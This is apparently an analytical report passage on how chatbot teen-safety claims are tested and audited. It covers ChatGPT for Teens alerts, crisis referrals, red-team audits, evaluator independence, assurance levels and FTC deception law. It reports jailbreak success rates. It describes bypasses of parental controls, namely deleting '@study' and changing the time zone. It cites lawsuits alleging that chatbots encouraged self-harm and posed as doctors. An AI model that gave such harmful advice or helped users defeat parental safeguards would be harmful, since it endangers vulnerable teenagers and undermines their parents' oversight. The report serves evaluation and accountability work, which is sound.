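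Even then, the two sides might disagree about whether the alerts work. OpenAI has trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before it alerts a parent, and says the alerts are "not real-time monitoring". It has also described its alerts about violence as "designed to be narrow". Common Sense Media compares ChatGPT with mental health apps for teenagers, some of which had someone phone a parent within 15 minutes of a disclosure. Faster and more sensitive alerts would catch more emergencies but would also cause more false alarms and expose more private conversations. OpenAI could at least publish how many alerts it sends, how long they take and how many missed cases its reviewers later find. Torney and Radesky asked for much of this in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* on the day of the launch.

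### Crisis referrals

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the testers' 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. The testers sent those 201 from accounts for 13-year-olds before and after the launch. The share of responses that offered any hotline, named professional or general medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals is based on the 74% figure.

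That fall is well within chance, if each prompt got one response in each round. The fall in responses that named a hotline, from 33% to 23%, is harder to dismiss, since the same rough calculation used for GPT-5 gives a score of about 2.2. The overall figure also hides large changes in both directions:

| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before launch | Named a hotline after launch |
|---|---|---|
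| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI answered that its own, larger data showed an increase in the hotlines displayed to users under 18 over the same period. Both sides could be right, because Common Sense Media's average depends on how many prompts it wrote about each subject, while OpenAI's depends on what teenagers type. For example, if teenagers had raised only suicide and substance use, in equal numbers, then at the rates in the table they would have seen a hotline in 46% of responses before the launch and about 68% after it.

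OpenAI's total could also have risen because more teenagers were using ChatGPT, or because it was showing hotlines to people who didn't need them. The testers found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the clinicians thought none of them called for one. To resolve the disagreement, OpenAI would need to publish the share of relevant conversations in which a hotline appeared, separately for each subject.

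It is also unclear how much a hotline number should count. The testers' clinical reviewers thought that much of the advice was sound and that some of it had improved. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult in 94% of the responses, up from 87%. For a 13-year-old with symptoms of depression, that may be more useful than a hotline. But the responses also became less urgent, and the share that contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was in immediate danger, fell from virtually all to 13%.

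The Center for Countering Digital Hate criticized GPT-5 for prolonging risky conversations, and Common Sense Media criticized ChatGPT for the same thing. But a company that responded by removing every question and offer would also remove safety checks such as "Are you safe right now?" Both testers and companies need to distinguish these checks from offers that prolong the conversation, such as "Would you like me to continue?"

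The testers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and late September, so they can't tell whether the new teen settings caused any of the differences between their before and after results. A parent may not care about the cause, but OpenAI would need to know it to fix the problem.

### Age prediction

Teenagers who register as adults get the teen version only if OpenAI's age-estimating program detects them. In *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI promised in January 2026 that when it isn't confident about someone's age, "we default to a safer experience".

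Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would move users who seemed to be minors to its teen version, using several accounts that gave the user's age as 19. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle school, locker combinations and needing a ride from their parents. They told ChatGPT that they were 13, and its replies acknowledged this. None of the accounts moved to the teen version.

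OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. If so, a seven-day test was too short to show that the system fails. The testers had no obvious way to know this, because neither the January announcement nor OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, mentions the two weeks. A three-week test would be much fairer.

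Even a longer test would be flawed, because the people typing would still be adults. If the program detected adult habits despite the talk of lockers and puberty, it may have been right to leave the accounts alone. Real teenagers who had registered as adults would provide better evidence, but researchers would need consent from the teenagers and their parents. OpenAI could also publish how often the program misses minors whose ages the company has confirmed another way.

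OpenAI says users get some extra content protections while they wait, though these are weaker than the ones in ChatGPT for Teens. That may be what it meant by "a safer experience". The testers saw no change in safeguards, but a new account might have had the interim protections from the start. Comparing new accounts with ones OpenAI has already classified as adult would show whether those protections exist and how much effect they have.

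There seems to be good reason for ChatGPT to apply the full teen protections as soon as someone says "I'm 13", and to investigate later. Some adults would say it as a joke or as part of a story and be put in the teen version, but they could get out by verifying their age. A child whom the system treats as an adult may not know that any protections are missing. Adults who don't want to submit a selfie or an ID would disagree with this approach.

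### Study Hours

The two sides in the dispute over Study Hours agree on almost all the facts. A parent can choose hours when new chats start in Study Mode, which is supposed to guide students through their homework instead of doing it for them. The testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the word "@study" from a message. ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

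OpenAI confirmed to Fried that this was intentional. It said it had consulted education experts and teenagers, and had chosen a flexible feature over a hard parental lock. Its announcement in August had said only that Study Mode would be "on by default" during those hours, and Common Sense Media accepts that the help page describes the feature accurately. But "Study Hours" appears in a menu of parental controls next to "Quiet Hours", which does block access, so many parents would assume that both are locks.

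Teenagers can get around the setting, and nobody has published evidence on whether it makes them study more than they otherwise would. OpenAI could report how often students stay in Study Mode when it starts automatically. The related results with Study Mode off are discouraging. New reminders to use it appeared in 91% of the 80 homework tests, but ChatGPT did the assignment in all of them, up from about 80% before the launch.

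The testers found that a teenager could get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. OpenAI's help page says that the setting "blocks access", so the feature fails by the company's definition as well as the testers'.

### The app, the API and the version

These disputes share several causes, and the most basic is that the two sides may be testing different things. A Canadian audit from June 2026 shows how difficult it is to be sure whether they are. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made 420 multi-message attempts to get harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, and 145 of them (35%) fully succeeded. They tested both the API and the consumer app, except for Meta AI, which had no public API at the time.

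| Chatbot | Harmful content through the API | Harmful content in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Claude's Haiku model produced harmful content in 2% of 60 attempts through the API, and the auditors found that the Claude app was also good at refusing. Each system was tested with roughly 60 attempts, so the small difference between Gemini's app and API could easily be chance.

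The ChatGPT app's better result seems to support OpenAI's complaint about API tests, but the auditors couldn't tell whether it came from the app's safeguards, its model, or both. They found that the app usually used a smaller version of the GPT-5.3 model they had tested through the API, and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, an outsider would need OpenAI to supply the same model with and without them.

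Updates can have just as large an effect. When Stamatis and colleagues sent the Center's 30 prompts to three OpenAI models, the rate of harmful answers was 20% for GPT-5, 52% for GPT-5.1 and 43% for GPT-5.2. (The paper's significance tests for GPT-5.2 don't match its percentages, so the 43% may be wrong.) A campaign group that tested GPT-5.1 and a company that defended GPT-5 could therefore make conflicting claims about "ChatGPT" that are both true.

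The language of a test can also affect its results. The Canadian auditors got harmful content from one Gemini model in 77% of their attempts in English but 47% in French. A company that averaged its results over many languages could report a very different number from a group that tested only in English.

### Hard cases and ordinary use

Testers also choose prompts for different purposes. *Beyond Simulations* reports that GPT-5.1 answered safely all 2,000 times when given a standard set of blunt requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but gave harmful answers to the Center's prompts 52% of the time.

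Both sets of prompts are artificial, so the researchers compared tests like these with real use. They analyzed 20,000 conversations between Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so this is a company's study of its own product.

An AI grader flagged 800 conversations that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's separate warning system had already caught 456 of them. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and found a real risk in 80. Ash had provided crisis resources in 77 of those and missed the other three, which were about self-harm, not suicide.

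This rate is very low, but how low depends on which conversations are counted. Three misses are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations, but most of those involved no risk that Ash could have missed. The paper also gives a rate of 0.38%, based on the 800 flagged conversations. Excluding the 264 in which the clinicians found no risk raises it to about 0.56%. The true rate could be higher because nobody reviewed the conversations that the AI grader didn't flag, and the researchers acknowledge that their figure is a lower bound.

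In the artificial tests, Ash gave harmful answers to about 6% of the Center's prompts. The researchers conclude that such tests can misjudge how a system behaves in real use. They are probably right, but their comparison changes three things at once. The artificial tests used different prompts and ran the model without the warning system that real users had. They also counted harmful answers, while the study of real conversations counted missing crisis resources. A conversation could include a hotline and still contain harmful advice, as the families suing OpenAI allege.

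Real conversations included things that test writers would probably never think of. One person used a private code of shapes and colors for thoughts of self-harm and how serious they were. The warning system missed the code when it appeared by itself, but the model interpreted it correctly and provided crisis resources. Another person mentioned self-harm only by its initials, in the last message of a conversation, and this was one of the three misses.

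We can't infer from these results how often ChatGPT or Gemini fails, because Ash's developer built it for mental health support and people choose it for that. But a company could use the same method on a general chatbot.

### Short and long conversations

Single-prompt tests are easy to run and grade, but they can miss failures that develop slowly. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still missed other conditions. In longer conversations, "performance degraded dramatically", according to the passage Harrison Dupré quotes in *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

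This doesn't always make outside tests harsher than company tests. The Center's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o used individual prompts, while OpenAI's tests that month used very long conversations that had already gone wrong. Each kind of test could reveal failures that the other would miss.

### What counts as harm, and who decides

A test that counts only harmful answers will give a perfect score to a chatbot that refuses to say anything. Steel and colleagues defend this kind of test. They argue that companies already have a competitive reason to avoid making a chatbot too cautious, because annoyed users leave, but may never hear about someone their chatbot harmed. This is a good reason to test for harmful answers, but a chatbot that is useless to a distressed person can also do harm, and that person may not complain either.

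In another of the tests, the researchers asked questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. Ash rightly almost never gave direct answers to the most dangerous questions. But it also gave direct answers only 5% of the time to the safest ones, such as which state has the highest suicide rate, while all three GPT models answered those directly every time. A parent might find Ash's caution reassuring, though a student writing a report would probably think it was broken.

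One of Ash's three misses is even harder to judge. The chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm but never gave a hotline number in that conversation. The user later thanked the chatbot and wrote that the urge had gone away. This was a failure by the study's standard, though the user would presumably have called it a success. Still, one grateful comment doesn't show that leaving out the number was wise.

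Differences between graders also make test results disagree. Stamatis and colleagues used an AI model to score the Center's prompts, while Common Sense Media used its own testers and a panel of clinicians. Common Sense Media didn't calculate how often its graders agreed. Doctors in the study of simulated patients agreed only moderately about which replies were concerning, so replacing one careful panel with another could change a failure rate considerably.

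Different definitions of harm are one of the easier causes to investigate, because graders can work from old transcripts. OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate could each score the same 240 answers from GPT-5 and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote them. If their scores were far apart, the dispute would be largely about what counts as harm. If the scores were close, OpenAI would have to check whether the app's safeguards or the October update explained the disagreement, and could test both with the same 120 prompts.

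## What makes a test independent, and what would verify a safety claim?

Outsiders need OpenAI's help to run most of the experiments that would settle these disputes, which can make them dependent on the company. Independence is a matter of degree, because a tester can be independent in some respects and not others. At least five things affect it: who pays for the test, who chooses the questions, who controls access to the product, who scores the answers, and who may publish the results.

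*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and joint tests by government AI safety institutes. It finds that teams that designed a test but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access behind it had partial independence at most. In a 2025 joint test, for example, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Kenyan staff co-authored the results, but that doesn't show whether Kenya could repeat the test alone.

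The table applies the five parts to the main ways of testing AI models and chatbots.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who controls access | Who scores | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own clinicians | The company | The company | The company | The clinicians | The company |
| Evaluators working inside a company | Varies | Both, by agreement | The company | The evaluators | The evaluators, within agreed limits |
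| Companies testing each other | The tester | The tester | The rival | The tester | The tester |
| Campaign groups | Donors, sometimes including companies | The group | The company, through its public app or API | The group | The group |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute leading the test | Mostly the company | Mostly the leading institute | The institutes |

OpenAI's clinicians had some independence in scoring, and they rated the October 2025 update less favorably than the automated grader did. But OpenAI chose what the clinicians compared and which parts of their work the public saw.

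In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August. Each company knew from experience where models tend to fail, and neither needed the other to approve its questions. However, they tested through the API with some safeguards relaxed, so the results apply more to the models than to ChatGPT or the Claude app. Rivals also have mixed motives, since a company might like to embarrass a competitor but might also go easy on one that will test its own models next.

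Government institutes don't depend on industry for money, but few of them study what worries parents. Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, counts a dozen national institutes and notes that they focus mainly on national security.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than a campaign group can, but they have to negotiate for that access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies reasonably feared losing trade secrets,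 but another person told Reuters that the information a company wants to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

Two days after that story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chooses them.

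In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside groups. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and its choice of partners but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

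One of the four groups, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI has agreed that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This right is useful because readers who know what the evaluators couldn't examine can judge how much weight to give the findings.

Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. These subjects are important, but neither project examines how ChatGPT treats a teenager in crisis, and the testers most interested in teenagers currently have some of the worst access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in *Key Institutional Considerations for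 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that current plans for outside verification concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect more common harms.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on May 5, 2026, with a budget of $20 million a year, according to CNN. Common Sense Media (2026) named several wealthy individuals and the Walton Family Foundation as philanthropic funders. The three "industry-related" funders it named are Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

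Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense Media's AI work, compares the Institute to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. But insurers, not carmakers, fund the highway institute, and they lose money when cars are dangerous. His other example, Underwriters Laboratories, is closer, because manufacturers pay it to certify their products. Reed writes that after it introduced a tougher standard for hairdryers, electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to one in seven years. A tester can therefore take manufacturers' money and still make products safer. Still, it is much easier to agree on whether a hairdryer is safe than on whether a chatbot is, and the Institute's ratings depend partly on its researchers' judgment.

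The Youth AI Safety Institute has several safeguards against influence. According to its methodology, it asks a company for information before testing but completes the assessment even if the company doesn't reply. It shows the company its findings before publication and considers factual corrections, but the company can't approve or edit the work. A conflict-of-interest policy keeps current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organizations off the advisory board.

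Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press asked Reed about the conflict of interest in an interview, *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026). Reed answered that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes, and that people can judge the Institute by its rigor. Geoffrey Fowler, who runs its public engagement, also promised that funders "get no say over what we publish", in a passage quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026).

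These promises cover direct interference, but people who need a grant renewed may avoid conflict with a funder without being asked to. The risk depends on how much each company gives, and the Youth AI Safety Institute lists its funders without the amounts. In other kinds of auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. On a $20 million budget, that threshold would be $2 million to $3 million from one company.

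The Institute's parent organization, Common Sense Media, has also worked with OpenAI politically. In January 2026 they merged two competing California ballot initiatives on children and AI into one that both organizations supported (Common Sense Media, 2026).

In October the Youth AI Safety Institute gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating and called on OpenAI to stop marketing it for the time being. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's funding didn't buy it a gentle review. But funding could also affect which products the Institute tests first, or how it treats another funder. Anthropic is a funder, and Claude's Moderate rating is the mildest among the major chatbots. Favoritism isn't needed to explain that, since ADL and the study of simulated patients also put Claude first. Google isn't on the list of funders, and its AI search features got the same rating as ChatGPT for Teens.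 With so few products, the ratings can't show much about whether funding affects them.

The OpenAI Foundation's decision on whether to keep funding the Institute will be informative. If it stops, other testers will learn that a harsh rating can lose them funding. Meanwhile, the Institute could reassure skeptics with fairly little effort by publishing the size and length of each grant, announcing in advance which products it will test, and letting an unrelated group rescore some of its transcripts.

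### Campaigners have incentives too

A harsh rating can also benefit the organization that gives it. Alarming results attract press coverage and support for new laws, and Common Sense Media campaigns for such laws. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids* reports that the group's founder, Jim Steyer, pushes for regulation from the outset and that the group gets only half of its funding from philanthropy.

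Reed told Hendrix that the Institute would provide only evidence and ratings, not advocacy. Five months later, the Institute asked OpenAI to pause its marketing and keep teenagers off ChatGPT. These requests may be good advice, but they seem to go beyond evidence and ratings.

Groups that study catastrophic risks face similar suspicions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, so even an evaluator with no financial ties might miss the same things the company does.

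Most people who spend months testing chatbots probably have opinions about them. So it helps if testers publish their questions and scoring rules, ideally before they see any answers, so that people with different opinions can check the work.

### What outsiders can't see

A crash tester can buy the same car as everyone else, and the manufacturer can't change it overnight. Chatbot testers can't be sure they have the same version as other users, and the company can change it at any time, often without telling them. They also can't see production traffic or the company's internal tests. Without those tests, they can't tell whether the company knew about a failure before launch or published only its better results.

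Kalkar and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model for sharing sensitive data. Under the Act, researchers must show that their request is necessary and proportionate to their purpose. The company can object and offer other data, and researchers may have to work in a "data vault", which restricts what they can copy or keep. For AI verification, the paper suggests an arbitrator should make the final decision when the two sides can't agree.

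A company may still withhold something important. Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to report what they couldn't assess, and to be free to conclude that the evidence was insufficient. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and argue that auditors should draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason. This seems right for a company that advertises a safety feature, since otherwise it could do better by hiding a bad result than by disclosing it.

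Contracts can prevent some of these disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access to systems, information and staff before the review begins. This would make it harder for a company to restrict access just as evaluators were following up on something worrying.

### Protecting people who test in good faith

Campaign groups and academics usually have no contract beyond the terms of use they accept when they open an account. Companies write these terms to deter misuse, but the terms can also deter testing. A researcher who repeatedly asks about self-harm may look like the user a company wants to ban, and a researcher who poses as a 14-year-old may be breaking a rule against giving false details. Brundage and colleagues warn that researchers may avoid such work, or keep quiet about the results, for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action.

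One proposal is a "safe harbor", a legal or contractual protection from lawsuits and account suspensions for people who test in good faith. In return, testers would have to follow published rules, disclose problems responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. Companies could offer this without legislation by publishing a policy that permits testing and promises not to retaliate, as many already do for security researchers who report software flaws.

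People seeking dangerous material could claim to be testers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require anyone relying on the protection to show that they had followed the rules. Registering a test plan beforehand would make that easier to show, but it could also alert the company, which might then treat the tester's account differently. To prevent that, an independent body could hold the plan until the test was over.

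The proposal would also exclude conduct that is illegal in itself. It might therefore do little for someone testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, because making or possessing such images is a serious crime in many countries. Lawmakers would have to authorize such testing separately.

### Four levels of assurance

Even an independent test with good access can be shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicating how much confidence an audit deserves. They are meant for companies making the most advanced models, and the risks to be audited include facilitation of self-harm.

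| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can use | What they could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with the option of turning off some filters; a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
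| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company's tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | The claim is very likely true and remains so | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
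| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The authors say their cost estimates are very uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, the Youth AI Safety Institute could pay for more than 30 audits a year at the lowest level, so access may be a bigger obstacle than money.

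At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Kalkar and colleagues favor a shared fund, with part of it reserved for second opinions when a company disputes a finding.

An audit's conclusion would apply only while its assumptions held. If a company changed the model or relaxed a filter, the certificate would be downgraded or flagged for review. This would suit chatbots much better than an annual certificate, because a small change to a threshold can alter what happens to a user in crisis.

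### Working through one claim

Many parents would probably understand OpenAI's promise to mean that "parents are alerted when a teen is at risk", but the actual promise is narrower. The tests of ChatGPT for Teens raised serious doubts about the alerts but did not show how often they fail for real families.

An auditor would first need a version of the claim that could turn out to be false, such as "When a teenager on a linked account shows a serious risk of self-harm, a parent receives an alert within 24 hours in at least 90% of cases." Clinicians would have to define "serious risk" in writing, with examples. The company or a regulator should choose the 90% and the 24 hours before the audit starts, so nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

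The words "on a linked account" greatly limit what the claim covers. Suppose a fifth of teenage users have linked accounts, they are as likely as other teenagers to be at risk, and the system catches 60% of those who are. Parents would get an alert for only 12% of all at-risk teenage users (0.2 × 0.6). A company could truthfully advertise the 60% figure even though a parent might reasonably care more about the 12%.

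The auditor would need the date each account was linked, every automated flag, each human reviewer's decision, and the time each alert reached a parent. A record of changes to the models and thresholds would show which version produced which results. Most importantly, the auditor would need conversations that produced no alert.

Checking only the alerts would reveal false alarms but no missed cases. If *C* is the number of correct alerts and *M* is the number of real cases that triggered no alert, the share of cases missed is *M* / (*C* + *M*). The company knows how many alerts it sent, and clinicians can review them to find *C*. *M* is hard to estimate because missed cases are rare and spread among a huge number of ordinary conversations.

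Suppose that a million linked accounts are active in a week and that 1,500 of the teenagers are at serious risk. The company sends alerts for 1,000 accounts, and clinicians find that 900 of them were correct. The other 600 cases are missed, so the true miss rate is 40%. A random sample of 10,000 accounts without alerts would contain only about six of the missed cases. From six cases, an auditor could estimate only that the miss rate was between about 20% and 59%, and would have to read the private conversations of thousands of teenagers to make that estimate.

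The auditor could make the search more efficient by running a second, deliberately oversensitive detector on all the conversations. Suppose it flags 20,000 accounts, of which 1,200 are real cases. Clinicians could read a random 2,000 of those accounts and would expect to find about 120 cases. If parents had received alerts in 72 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, plus or minus about 9 points. This estimate would be much better than one made without the second detector, and it would require a fifth of the reading.

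This method assumes that the second detector is as likely to catch a case the company's system missed as any other case, which is probably too optimistic. Both might miss a teenager who uses a private code, like the Ash user who described self-harm in shapes and colors, and the true miss rate would then be higher than estimated. Reading a random sample of the accounts that neither system flagged would help, but even if a sample of 3,000 contained no missed cases, there could still be nearly 1,000 among the rest. The auditor could also send coded and indirect disclosures from test accounts to see which ones go undetected.

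The auditor should publish the false alarm rate along with the miss rate, because the company could get a miss rate of zero by alerting every parent every day.

### What each level could establish

An AAL-1 audit could establish whether alerts work on test accounts. With OpenAI's cooperation, auditors could link several hundred accounts, wait until the alerts were active, and send disclosures written by clinicians. They might find that a particular version sent an alert for 70% of those disclosures within a day. This would resolve much of the argument about new and old accounts, but it would not show how often the alerts miss disclosures from real teenagers.

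AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors could plausibly estimate that rate, provided they chose the sample of real conversations themselves. They could also interview the human reviewers and check whether staff had time to read every serious flag. They would still have to assume that the records were complete and that the company was not actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3, the auditors could repeat the measurement every month and learn immediately when OpenAI changed a threshold, so they could tell parents whether the alerts still worked. An AAL-4 audit would also look for deliberate cheating, such as deleting conversations or giving special treatment to accounts the company suspected were tests.

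AAL-4 seems excessive for this claim. Parents could learn most of what they need to know from a moderate audit and a monthly measurement of the miss rate. Neither would require access to the company's most valuable secrets, such as how it trains its models.

### Keeping the conversations private

The second detector could run on OpenAI's own systems, so that people outside the company would see only a small share of conversations. Clinicians would read the selected ones on secure computers that prevent copying, after names and other identifying details had been removed as far as possible. Only totals would be released, and the auditor could combine very small groups so that nobody could recognize a particular child.

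In principle, auditors could analyze data without seeing it. Brundage and colleagues describe software from OpenMined that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried in a secure computing environment, though only on small systems not in public use. Someone would still have to read a few conversations to decide whether the detector was right.

OpenAI's reviewers already read some teenagers' messages before the company sends an alert, so the audit would mainly intrude on teenagers whom nobody had flagged. OpenAI should explain this when families link their accounts. Letting families opt out would respect their wishes but could bias the result, so the auditor should publish how many opted out.

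Finally, a clinician may find a teenager who is in danger now and whose parents have not been alerted. The audit would need a way to send that case to OpenAI's crisis reviewers immediately, even though this would reveal part of the sample to the company. The auditor should record the missed alert first, so the company doesn't get credit for a case the audit caught.

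## Can a developer be held liable for a false safety claim?

In the United States, a company can owe penalties for a false safety claim even without proof that its chatbot injured anyone. State attorneys general have relied on this principle in most of their recent suits against OpenAI and Character.AI. None of those suits had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so nobody knows how well the principle works against chatbot developers.

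### What makes a claim deceptive

Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) set out a three-part test that the agency still uses. Consumers can't sue under the federal law, but every state has a similar law, and Florida's courts define deception in almost the same words as the FTC.

The first part of the test is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The statement can be implied, and the FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied promise that it is fit for its purpose. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, explains that the government doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim, because the claim only has to be likely to mislead.

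The second part concerns how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. If a company aims a claim mainly at one group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A promise about parental alerts should therefore mean what an ordinary parent takes it to mean. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, even if most people understood the claim correctly.

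Finally, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect people's decisions about the product. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material, so this element is rarely hard to prove in chatbot cases. The FTC also doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, according to Fair's (2019) outline of advertising law.

Under the FTC's Statement on Advertising Substantiation, a company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so an advertisement can break the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. How much evidence the company needs depends on, among other things, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. If the company says that tests prove something, it must have those tests.

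The FTC has applied this duty to AI products. In 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The same year, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general writing.

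Vague praise is mostly exempt. The FTC doesn't pursue what lawyers call puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously, such as "the best coffee in the world".

### Three claims under the test

OpenAI writes on its website that safety is "core to our mission". A court would probably treat this line by itself as puffery or a statement of aims, since no test could prove it false. But the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement creates, so the line might contribute to a deceptive message if it appeared beside more specific assurances.

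The promise that linked parents can "receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations" is much easier to challenge. It describes a function that either works or doesn't, and parents may well choose ChatGPT because of it. The word "limited" gives OpenAI some protection, but the company's failure to mention the three-hour wait at the launch could count as a misleading omission. Under the evidence duty, OpenAI should also have had good reason before the launch to believe that alerts would arrive in the situations it intended them for.

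OpenAI's figure of 65-80% fewer undesirable responses is the most precise of the three claims, but it may be easier to defend than the promise about alerts because OpenAI had measurements to support it and published its clinicians' less flattering results in the same report. A critic could still argue that the figure misleads by omission, since OpenAI gave no starting failure rate for real conversations and readers might mistake the figure for a reduction in actual harm. To win, a state would probably need internal records showing that the measurement was unsound or that OpenAI had left out contradictory results.

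### The states' suits

The table lists the main state suits over safety claims. It omits California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI because that suit concerns the company's autonomous agents, not its chatbot's conversations.

| Suit | Filed | Central claim the state calls false | Later events or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky against Character.AI | January 2026 | The service was safe for young users | State made more of the complaint public in October; company filed for bankruptcy that month |
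| Pennsylvania against Character.AI | May 2026 | A chatbot was a licensed doctor | Company filed for bankruptcy in October |
| Florida against OpenAI | June 2026 | ChatGPT was safe, reliable and well tested | State asked for outside guardrails in September |
| Eight states against OpenAI | October 14, 2026 | ChatGPT was safe and trustworthy | Eight separate state courts |
| Texas against OpenAI | October 23, 2026 | ChatGPT was safe and reliable | Collin County district court |

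Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders over marketing that presented the service as safe for young people. The state brought five counts and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). It cites chatbots modeled on characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street* as evidence that the service attracted children. It also alleges that chatbots calling themselves therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice.

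In October the state released passages it had previously kept confidential. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that they describe chatbots advising users to harm themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that one passage quotes an email a user sent to the company's help center in March 2025 to report a chatbot's abusive messages. The email could show what the company knew, which may affect whether a court considers a violation willful, but one email can't show how common such messages were. The state says that some of the users were children, but the passages don't give the users' ages.

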